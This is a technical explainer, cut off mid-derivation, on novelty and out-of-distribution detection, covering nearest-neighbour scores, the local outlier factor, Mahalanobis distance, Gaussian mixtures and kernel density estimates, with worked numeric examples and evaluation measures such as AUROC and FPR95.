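# Novelty detection by distance and by density, and why density estimates mislead in high dimensions

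## What does it mean to detect a novel input, and how is a detector judged?

Novelty detection means deciding whether a new input resembles the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Two old families of methods do this. One measures how far the input lies from the training examples, and the other fits a probability density to those examples and flags inputs where the density is low. Both work reasonably well when an input consists of a few measurements, such as the temperature and vibration of a gearbox. They become less reliable on images, which consist of thousands of numbers, and density models in particular often assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

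An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. In the basic form of the task, the detector has only the training data, with no examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet later, and must judge each input alone. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, therefore treat the task as a statistical test on a single observation. This is much harder than testing a thousand new inputs together, when their average can be compared with that of the training data. They also prove that no detector beats chance against every possible alternative, so a claim that a detector works can only apply to particular kinds of unfamiliar input.

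If both distributions were known, the best score would be the input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result that no other score detects more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. We can estimate the denominator from the training data, but those data contain no information about the numerator, so distance and density methods have to work without it.

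### Why it matters, and what people call it

An ordinary classifier has no option to reject an input. If it has ten classes, it returns ten probabilities that add up to one, whatever the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network they had trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. Part of the reason is that the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, uses the exponential, so a modest lead in raw output can become a large lead in probability. They worried that a medical model might confidently classify a case that should have gone to a doctor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the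 driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training.

The field has too many names for this. Yang and colleagues sort out five of them:

- Outlier detection starts from a finished collection and looks for the odd items in it. The other four learn from training data first and judge new inputs afterwards.
- Anomaly detection looks for departures from a defined normal state, such as a scratch on a factory part.
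- Novelty detection looks for new kinds of thing, usually without any suspicion that something has gone wrong.
- Open set recognition adds the demand that the system still classify the familiar inputs correctly.
- OOD detection mostly means the same as open set recognition, though it covers a wider range of tasks and methods.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) complain in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, that researchers develop and compare methods separately under these different names while pursuing essentially the same goal.

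Researchers disagree about which differences should count as novel. If a system trained on sharp photographs of dogs receives a blurred one, the pixels have changed (covariate shift) but the class has not (a change of class is semantic shift). Zhang, Yang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognise it. Yang and colleagues accept that as the usual view but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the system to reject anything that deviates from the training data. A distance or density computed from raw pixels uses no labels, so it responds to both blur and new classes without distinguishing between them.

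### Scores, thresholds and two ways of grading them

Most detectors compute a novelty score, a number that is higher when the input looks less like the training data. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it.

Suppose the developers have kept 1,000 familiar inputs out of training. They score all of them, sort the scores from low to high, and put the threshold just above the 950th. The detector then accepts 950 of these inputs and wrongly flags the other 50. The inputs must be kept out of training because a training example is at distance zero from itself, so its score would be far too low. Setting the threshold this way requires no OOD inputs.

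Evaluating a detector requires out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. One measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. If 347 of 1,000 OOD images have novelty scores below that threshold, the FPR95 is 34.7%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported this figure in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* for a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with pictures of other things as the OOD set and low classifier confidence as the novelty score. Their own method, which flattens the classifier's probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it, reduced the FPR95 to 4.3%. They tuned it on 1,000 images from the same OOD set. Zhang, Yang and colleagues identify this practice as a source of overoptimistic results, although Liang and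 colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, has two definitions in the literature. Liang and colleagues call the familiar inputs "positive", so their false positives are OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar. *OpenOOD v1.5* and Paplhám and colleagues call the OOD inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one each paper reports. FPR95 below always follows Liang and colleagues' definition.

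The other common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, though many papers write these as 100% and 50%. The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the pairwise probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is the same whichever group is called positive.

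AUROC measures only ranking. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel used low confidence as the novelty score and got an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise images that drew 91% confidence from the digit classifier. The AUROC was high because real digits usually drew higher confidence than the noise did.

A weak detector, whose score carries hardly any information, therefore has an AUROC near 0.5. At 0.05, the score carries a lot of information but ranks inputs in the wrong order, so in 95% of pairs the familiar input looks more novel than the OOD one. With the threshold from the example above, this detector lets through at least 94.7% of the OOD inputs. (Every OOD input it flags outranks 95% of the familiar ones, so flagging more than 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the OOD inputs would raise the AUROC above 0.05.) Reversing the sign of the score would give 0.95, but nobody would know to do that without having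 seen the OOD inputs, and the reversed score might fail on other kinds of OOD input. Milder cases occur in ordinary benchmarking. Among the nearly forty methods that Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested, one averaged 0.38 on a group of OOD sets that they had labelled as easy.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which matters a great deal in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could catch all 100 OOD inputs among 100,000 while also flagging 5% of the familiar ones. That would produce 4,995 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be wrong.

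### Density, probability mass and bits per dimension

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point, so it is not itself a probability and can exceed 1. Adding up the density over a region gives the region's probability mass, which is the chance that a sample falls there.

A region can have high density and still contain few samples. Suppose a distribution spreads 99% of its mass evenly between 0 and 10, and the remaining 1% evenly between 12 and 12.001. The density is 0.99 / 10 = 0.099 in the first interval and 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 in the second. The second interval is therefore about a hundred times denser, although only one sample in a hundred falls there. If a faulty sensor started sending readings of 12.0005, a detector that flags low density would rate every one of them as more familiar than 99% of the genuine data. Its AUROC would be 0.005, even if its density estimates were exactly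 correct. Researchers dispute whether something similar happens with images.

The densities that models give images are too extreme to write out in full. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If a model gave each value a density of 1/8 on average (using the geometric mean), the density of the whole image would be (1/8)^3,072, or 2^−9,216. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the density, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood serves as a novelty score.

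Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of dimensions. For the image above it is 9,216 / 3,072 = 3. A lower value means a higher likelihood. As a baseline, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible levels of each colour value scores 8 bits per dimension.

Dividing by the number of dimensions makes the numbers readable but also makes large differences look small. Two images of this size that differ by 0.1 bits per dimension differ by 307 bits in total, so the model gives one a density about 10⁹² times that of the other. Two figures are comparable only when the pixel values use the same scale. Using values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 256 lowers the figure for the same image by 8 bits per dimension and can make it negative.

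### The image sets, and near and far

Almost all the experiments on this subject use a few public collections of images:

- MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- Fashion-MNIST has greyscale images of clothing in the same format.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- SVHN has colour images of house numbers, cropped from street-view photographs.
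- CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution than the CIFAR images.

A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and uses another as the OOD inputs. The difficulty of detection depends on the pair, so benchmarks divide OOD sets into near and far. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data in content and style, while far-OOD inputs differ plainly in both. For a system trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Yang and colleagues put CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, in the near group. The far group holds MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of scenes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups.

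Near-OOD detection is hard partly because the two sets can overlap. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the "automobile" class of CIFAR-10 and the "bus" class of CIFAR-100 both contain many vans. It also reports a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer among the CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. Detection in real use can be harder than on the near group. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes an "adjacent" group for such cases. For example, the same face may appear in both sets with different expressions.

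The labels "near" and "far" also depend on how the OOD sets are sorted. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so there is no obvious way to decide which other images are similar in meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means hard to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) grouped the sets by measured distances between image features. It classed SVHN as "mid" for CIFAR-10, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues class it as "far".

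Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* results, using low classifier confidence to detect novelty gives an AUROC of 0.76 on near-OOD and 0.85 on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, but 0.80 on near-OOD and 0.78 on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 do worse than chance at detecting SVHN images, though most people would call the two datasets easy to tell apart.

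## How does distance to the training data flag a novel input?

The simplest distance method stores the training examples and scores a new input by its distance from the closest ones. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the data, only a rule for computing the distance between two inputs.

### The k-nearest-neighbour score

Suppose a detector monitors a gearbox through two measurements, temperature and vibration. It computes the k-nearest-neighbour score as follows:

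1. It stores each training example as a vector, which here is a list of two numbers.
2. It scales the measurements. From each temperature it subtracts the average training temperature, then divides by the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average). It does the same for vibration, so both end up with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It scales each new input with the same averages and standard deviations, and computes the distance from that input to every stored vector. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
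4. It sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest as the novelty score. Some versions take the mean of the k smallest instead.
5. It flags the input if the score exceeds the threshold, which the developers set on held-out familiar inputs.

The developers also choose k in advance. With k = 1, a single stray training example makes any input near it look familiar, so larger values are common.

Scoring by the k-th distance or by the mean of the k distances makes little difference. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as cases of one formula, which raises each of the k distances to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the mean, and as q grows the result approaches the largest of the k distances, which is the k-th. They compared the two scores on six datasets with 30 to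 4,970 measurements per example, and the mean had the higher AUROC on all six, by at most 0.034.

Database researchers developed the score between 1998 and 2000 for outlier detection, so they compared each item in a collection with all the others rather than with a separate training set. In *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, Knorr and Ng (1998) complained that almost all existing statistical tests handled one measurement at a time and required the data to follow a known distribution. They called an item an outlier if at least a fraction p of the dataset lay farther than a distance D from it. For data that follow a bell curve, p = 0.9988 and D = 0.13 standard deviations reproduce a textbook rule that flags anything three or more standard deviations from the mean.

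They tried this on statistics from the National Hockey League. One of the outliers was Alexander Mogilny, because hardly anyone else had a similar combination of figures. He was not extreme in any of the five columns they used, so a test of one column at a time would have missed him.

Knorr and Ng left the choice of D to the user and admitted that it might take trial and error. In 2000, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim objected to this in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets*. They also objected to the lack of a ranking, since an item with no neighbours within D was treated the same as an item with a few. They ranked every item by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Flagging the items for which this distance exceeds D gives the same result as the older rule, because an item's k-th neighbour lies beyond D exactly when fewer than k items lie within D.

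### The local outlier factor

The plain score applies one threshold to the whole dataset, so it works poorly when some familiar data are tightly packed and others are spread out. In the same year, *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues) described a dataset with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and one point just outside the tight cluster. If that point is closer to the tight cluster than the members of the loose cluster are to each other, every choice of p and D that flags it also flags members of the loose cluster.

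Their answer, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the spacing around an input with the spacing around its neighbours. It takes four definitions. Here x is the new input and o is one of its k nearest training points:

- The k-distance of o is the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour among the other training points.
- The reachability distance from x to o is the actual distance or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger.
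- The local reachability density of x is 1 divided by the mean reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours.
- The LOF of x is the average local reachability density of those k neighbours, divided by the local reachability density of x.

An LOF near 1 means that training points are about as closely spaced around the input as around its neighbours. A value well above 1 means that training points are much sparser around the input than around its neighbours. The second definition smooths the score by giving all inputs very close to o the same reachability distance, so small differences in their positions do not matter.

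Breunig and colleagues tested LOF on the 375 players of the German football league in 1998/99, using games played, goals per game and position. The third-strongest outlier was Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who scored seven goals in 34 games. No other goalkeeper scored, though seven goals was well below the league's maximum of 23.

### An example in which the two scores disagree

In this example, eight training points lie on a line. Four are close together at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and four are far apart at 10, 12, 14 and 16. The new inputs are 0.8 and 18, and k is 2.

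| | Input 0.8 | Input 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest training points | 0.3 and 0.2 | 16 and 14 |
| Distances to them | 0.5 and 0.6 | 2 and 4 |
| **Plain score (second distance)** | **0.6** | **4** |
| k-distances of the two neighbours | 0.2 and 0.1 | 4 and 2 |
| Reachability distances | 0.5 and 0.6 | 4 and 4 |
| Mean reachability distance of the input | 0.55 | 4 |
| Mean reachability distance of each neighbour | 0.15 | 3 |
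| **LOF** | **0.55 / 0.15 ≈ 3.67** | **4 / 3 ≈ 1.33** |

The plain score ranks 18 as far more novel, and LOF ranks 0.8 as more novel. (Dividing the mean reachability distances gives the LOF directly here because both neighbours of each input happen to have the same density.)

The order reverses because LOF compares each gap with the local spacing. The point 18 lies 2 beyond the end of the nearest cluster, where neighbouring points are also 2 apart, so it looks like the next point in the sequence. The point 0.8 lies only 0.5 beyond the nearest cluster, but that is five times the usual gap there. All eight training points have an LOF of exactly 1.

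Moving the threshold does not help the plain score. Familiar readings between 10 and 16 have second-neighbour distances between 1 and 2, so a threshold low enough to flag a distance of 0.8 would also flag all of these familiar readings.

Which ranking is better depends on whether small absolute changes matter. Suppose the readings come from a machine that idles near 0 and runs between 10 and 16. A reading of 0.8 could be the first sign of a fault at idle, in which case LOF correctly singles it out. If small changes are harmless, LOF raises a false alarm because the idle readings happened to vary very little.

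Researchers also disagree about how much this matters on real data. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (2016), a benchmark study, states that the plain score cannot detect local anomalies, which are points that are unusual only relative to their neighbourhood. But when Bouman and colleagues (2023) ran 32 algorithms on 52 tables of real data in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, the distance to the k-th neighbour significantly outperformed most of the others. A plain k-nearest-neighbour score came first even on the datasets with local anomalies.

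Gu and colleagues compared LOF with the mean neighbour distance and got mixed results. On a dataset of spoken letters with 617 measurements per example, LOF had an AUROC of 0.78 and the mean distance 0.72. On a cancer dataset with 30 measurements, LOF had 0.81 and the mean distance 0.98. Across 23 other datasets, LOF was the only method tested that performed worse than the rest. The mean distance therefore seems the safer default for tables of measurements, but LOF seems worth trying when parts of the familiar data clearly have very different densities.

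### Choosing k when the training data may be contaminated

A small k makes the score depend on a few possibly unrepresentative examples, and a large k makes it less sensitive to fine detail. *A Comparative Evaluation* recommends a value between 10 and 50. The developer of a novelty detector has no OOD examples for comparing values of k, whereas the developer of a classifier can try several and keep the one that classifies best.

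Rules for choosing k, the number of neighbours, differ widely. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) lists three from the LOF literature: five times the logarithm of the number of examples, 3% of the examples, and a constant 30. For 50,000 training images, these give about 54 (with the natural logarithm), 1,500 and 30. The paper also describes a method that looks for a k at which each item's LOF is close to the average LOF of its neighbours, on the assumption that neighbours should generally have similar scores.

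Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF over a range of k and keeping each point's highest LOF, rather than relying on a single k. They found that when k is below 10, some points have an LOF well above 1 even in uniformly distributed data. Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, uses this method with a default range of 10 to 40.

Sensitivity to k varies between applications. Two papers from February 2026 compute neighbour distances between learned features of time series. In *PaAno*, changing k from 1 to 10 moved the AUROC by less than 0.01 on both benchmarks. In *COMET*, the best k ranged from 3 to 20 depending on the dataset and the measure, and k = 1 gave the lowest score on four of five datasets by the paper's main measure.

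The choice of k matters more when the training data contain examples that should not be there. Suppose a faulty sensor added readings of 5 and 5.1 to the eight training points above, and later produces 5.05. With k = 2, the plain score is 0.05, as low as for a reading in the middle of the tight cluster. The LOF is 1, because the two faulty readings are just as isolated as the new one. Both detectors therefore classify the fault as familiar. With k = 3, the third neighbour is the training point at 0.3, so the plain score rises to 4.75. No reading between 10 and 16 scores above 4, so a threshold can separate the fault from normal operation.

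*Machine Learning Applications in Misuse and Anomaly Detection* (2020) states the general condition that k must exceed the number of times any one anomaly occurs in the training data. However, raising k also raises the novelty scores of rare but legitimate examples. If a driving dataset contains 20 photographs taken in snow and k is 30, the thirtieth neighbour of every new snow scene lies outside the snow photographs, so the scene may score as novel. Breunig and colleagues accordingly treat k in LOF as the size of the smallest group that should count as a cluster. A developer cannot tell from the distances alone whether 20 similar examples are a recurring fault or a rare normal condition.

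Exact duplicates cause a separate problem for LOF. If a training point has k or more copies, its mean reachability distance can be zero and its density infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

### Metric and scaling

Changing the distance function can change which input looks more novel. Suppose one input differs from its nearest training example by 1 in each of four measurements, and another differs from its own by 3 in only one measurement. The Euclidean distances are 2 and 3, so the second input is farther away. The Manhattan distances, which add up the absolute differences, are 4 and 3, so the first is farther away. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that their definition works with either distance, and also with specialised measures for comparing text documents.

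Scaling the features can matter just as much. Suppose the nearest training example for a gearbox is 60 °C with a vibration of 2 mm/s. One new input is 65 °C and 2 mm/s, and another is 60 °C and 5 mm/s. Without scaling, their distances are 5 and 3, so the warmer gearbox looks more novel. If the standard deviation is 10 °C for temperature and 0.5 mm/s for vibration, the scaled distances are 0.5 and 6, and the gearbox with the stronger vibration is far more novel.

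An unscaled search by Knorr and Ng has the same weakness. It picked out Chris Osgood, a hockey goalkeeper who had scored with his only shot of the season. His shooting percentage was therefore 100, while few players were much above 20. If the table had listed shooting success as a fraction, that gap of about 80 would have been 0.8, less than the difference between playing 50 games and 51.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every measurement equal weight, including uninformative ones. In images of handwritten digits, a pixel near the corner is almost always black and so has a tiny standard deviation. After scaling, a speck of dust there could affect the distance more than the shape of the digit does. *Anomaly Detection in Biological Early Warning Systems Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* reports a case in which LOF did best with unscaled data and 100 neighbours. Scaling each measurement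 separately also ignores correlations between them, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account.

Choosing which measurements to include raises a similar difficulty. Ramaswamy and colleagues ranked basketball players and found the outliers more interesting when they used only two or three statistics. They attribute this to distances becoming less informative as dimensions are added.

The main weakness of pixel distance for raw images is that it compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, and no choice of scale fixes this. Take a 32 by 32 greyscale image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 1,024 values by 1, so the shifted copy is √1,024 = 32 away from the original. A uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is only 16 away, because each pixel differs by 0.5. A detector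 trained on the original would therefore rate the blank grey image as more familiar than the shifted stripes. This is one reason researchers now usually measure distances between a network's learned features instead.

### Memory and search time

A nearest-neighbour detector has to keep its training data. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million values, or 154 megabytes at one byte each. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, at the common working size of 224 by 224 pixels, take up about 180 gigabytes. A straightforward search reads the whole training set for every new input.

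LOF takes extra computation to set up, because it needs the neighbours of every training point as well as those of the input. Comparing each of n training points with all the others takes about n² distance computations. The detector can then store each training point's k-distance and local density, so scoring a new input takes little more computation than it does with the plain score.

A detector that only has to accept or reject an input can stop searching once it has found k training examples within the threshold distance, because the remaining examples cannot make the input novel. Only novel inputs then require a full pass through the data. Knorr and Ng used this shortcut. Schwabacher and a co-author later modified the simple all-pairs search so that, on large real datasets, its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of examples rather than to the square of that number.

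Search trees instead save time by grouping nearby points into boxes and skipping any box that lies entirely farther away than the k-th nearest neighbour found so far. Ramaswamy and colleagues searched for the 100 strongest outliers among 101,000 points in two dimensions. Comparing all pairs took about five hours, and a search tree took less than five minutes. Their own method, which first discards whole clusters that cannot contain a top outlier, took about half a minute. In two dimensions, the tree was more than 60 times faster than comparing all pairs, but in ten it was only about six times faster, even without counting the time needed to build it. Breunig and colleagues also found that their index worked very well in two and five dimensions and degraded in ten and twenty.

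Images have thousands of dimensions, so the search for nearest neighbours is usually approximate, which means it can miss some of the true ones. One common method links each stored vector to several others near it. The search starts at some vector, moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the new input, and stops when no linked vector is closer than the current one. It computes distances to only a small part of the training set.

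These misses can raise the novelty score but never lower it, because a search that overlooks a true neighbour uses a more distant one instead. At a fixed threshold, approximate search can therefore make a familiar input look novel, but not the reverse. Developers can allow for most of these errors by setting the threshold with the same approximate search, which also inflates the scores of the held-out familiar inputs.

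## How does a fitted density flag a novel input?

A density method flags an input when the density fitted to the training data is low there. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed novelty detection as a safeguard for neural networks. He argued that one of the key factors limiting their use in industry was the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and that inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of errors. He tested the method on monitoring pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. Such problems have few dimensions compared with images. *Archive of the 3 Phase Oil Data* describes a synthetic dataset that models such a pipeline with 12 measurements per example.

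*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) had similarly recommended building a density model of the inputs alongside the classifier for fault monitoring, because training data rarely cover every fault.

A classifier's own probabilities cannot flag a novel input, because calculating them removes the information about how rare the input is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given an input x is the density of x within that class, times the overall frequency of the class, divided by the total density p(x). Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, works out the formula for two classes that follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the classes are equally frequent and the curves have means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Between x = 3 and x = 10, the probability of the second class rises from 98.2% to above 99.9999%, while p(x) falls from about 0.12 to 3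 × 10⁻¹⁵. The classifier's confidence increases as the input moves away from all the data, and only the density indicates that the input is unusual.

### Why flag low density?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio of an input's density among novel inputs to its training density p(x). If novel inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded region, their density there is a constant c, and the ratio is c / p(x). This ratio rises as p(x) falls, so low training density ranks inputs in the same order and is an equally good score.

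*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) restates this argument and credits Bishop with an earlier form, which concerns a single decision. If a share α of all inputs is novel, an input is more likely novel than familiar when αc > (1 − α)p(x), so the detector should flag it when p(x) < αc / (1 − α).

For example, suppose a healthy gearbox's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, and faulty readings are spread evenly between 0 and 200 °C. Then c is 1/200. If one reading in a hundred is faulty, the threshold on the density is about 0.00005, and the detector flags readings below 23.5 °C or above 96.5 °C. If one in ten is faulty, it flags readings below about 31 °C or above 89 °C. Changing α moves the threshold without changing how the readings are ranked, so Järve and colleagues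 can extend the result to the AUROC.

### How much depends on "uniformly"

As Järve and colleagues point out, the density of familiar inputs, p(x), can be the best possible score even when the OOD density isn't constant. This holds whenever the ratio of the OOD density to p(x) depends on the input only through p(x) and rises as p(x) falls. For example, suppose the familiar values of one measurement follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the novel values follow one with the same mean but variance 2. The density is still the best possible score, but its AUROC is only 0.61 because the two groups overlap so much.

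If the novel values instead have variance 1/2, they cluster more tightly around the mean. The ratio still depends on p(x) alone, but it now rises as p(x) rises. Flagging low density gives an AUROC of 0.39, and the same lemma implies that no score could do worse. The estimate of p(x) was exactly right in both cases, and only the distribution of novel inputs changed.

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose the density of a pressure reading is 0.3 at 1 bar and 0.1 at 4 bar, so 4 bar looks more novel. If the engineers record the natural logarithm of the pressure instead, the density at each point is multiplied by the pressure, because the logarithm puts high pressures closer together. The densities become 0.3 and 0.4, and now 1 bar looks more novel. Faults spread uniformly over pressure are not spread uniformly over its logarithm, so the optimality argument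 can hold for at most one of the two scales.

Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation might always make the OOD inputs uniform. One does exist for distributions that have a density, but anyone who knew it could derive the OOD density from it, which the detector does not have.

The assumption is false for images. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like static, whereas the OOD images that matter in practice, such as house numbers or faces, make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. The argument therefore shows that density is the best score for detecting static, but it does not extend to photographs.

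### A single Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density to fit is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. It needs the mean μ of the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. For an input x with d measurements, the negative log-likelihood is

−ln p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ ln |Σ| + (d/2) ln 2π

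The last two terms are the same for every input, and the product (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The negative log-likelihood is therefore half the squared distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank inputs identically. *Distributed Machine Learning in Materials that Couple Sensing, Actuation, Computation and Communication* (2016) uses the squared distance as a novelty score for readings from built-in sensors.

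Suppose the gearbox has temperature and vibration scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 because both rise with the load. Compare two readings:

- At (2, 2) the gearbox is hot and vibrates strongly, as it would under a heavy load.
- At (2, −2) it is just as hot but hardly vibrates.

Both readings are √8, or about 2.83, from the mean. Scaling each measurement separately cannot distinguish them, since both variances are already 1. The inverse of the covariance matrix has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it, so the squared Mahalanobis distances are

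- (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 for (2, 2)
- (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 for (2, −2)

The data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where both measurements rise together, and only 0.1 along the other diagonal. Dividing the squared distance of 8 by these variances gives the same 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2). About 12% of normal readings lie at least as far out as (2, 2), so a threshold that accepts 95% of normal readings also accepts (2, 2). The density at (2, −2) is lower than at (2, 2) by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶.

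A single Gaussian has only one peak, which can fall where there is no data. The eight training points from the nearest-neighbour example (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10, 12, 14 and 16) have a mean of about 6.6, so a Gaussian fitted to them has its highest density there. The machine never runs near 6.6, yet a reading there would count as more familiar than any of the eight points.

### Mixtures and kernel density estimates

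A Gaussian mixture adds several Gaussians together, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and weight:

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here N is the Gaussian density and the weights wⱼ sum to one. The usual fitting method divides each training example among the components in proportion to their weighted densities at that example, recomputes the means, covariances and weights from those shares, and repeats.

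For the eight points, one component fits the tight cluster (mean 0.15, standard deviation 0.11) and the other fits the loose cluster (mean 13, standard deviation 2.2). The density is now about 0.0013 at 6.5 and 0.036 at 16, so the gap between the clusters correctly looks novel. The density is about 10⁻⁷ at 0.8 and 0.007 at 18. Because each component has its own width, the mixture ranks 0.8 as more novel than 18, which agrees with the local outlier factor but not with the plain neighbour distance.

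Developers have to choose the number of components and stop any component from shrinking onto a single example, where its density would grow without limit. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* describes a method with fewer hand-picked settings and demonstrates it on medical signals. The method adds components during training and uses the same threshold then and afterward to decide what counts as novel.

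A kernel density estimate, or Parzen window estimate, goes further and puts a small bump on every training example:

p(x) = 1/(n hᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of training examples, K is usually a Gaussian with variance 1, and h is the width of the bumps. (*Distributed Machine Learning in Materials* prints the factor as 1/(nh), which is correct only for one dimension, but the error would not change a ranking at fixed h.) *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) contrasts the kernel estimate, which assumes no overall shape, with models such as the single Gaussian, which assume one and can be badly wrong when the data do not have it. Training a kernel estimate only requires choosing h. Scoring takes about as much memory and time as an exact nearest-neighbour search.

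The choice of h matters a great deal. These are the densities that a kernel estimate gives four readings, using the same eight training points:

| Reading | h = 0.1 | h = 1 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, just above the tight cluster | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.043 |
| 6.5, in the gap | 10⁻²⁶⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 11, between two loose points | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 16, a training point | 0.50 | 0.057 | 0.032 |

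With h = 0.1, the bumps are so narrow that 11, an ordinary running speed, looks far more novel than 0.8. With h = 5, they are so wide that the gap looks more familiar than 16, a reading in the training data. The middle value separates the gap from normal operation, but it still gives 0.8 a higher density than 11 because the same width applies to both clusters.

Developers can choose h without any OOD inputs by taking the value that gives held-out familiar inputs the highest average log-likelihood. They can't use the training examples for this because each one sits at the center of its own bump, so ever narrower bumps would always score higher.

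### The neighbour distance as a density estimate

A kernel estimate fixes the width and lets the number of nearby examples vary. The neighbour density estimate fixes the number k and lets the width vary:

1. Let r be the distance from the input x to its k-th nearest training example, and draw a ball of radius r around x.
2. The ball contains k of the n training examples, so its probability mass is roughly k/n.
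3. Its volume is V rᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π in a plane).
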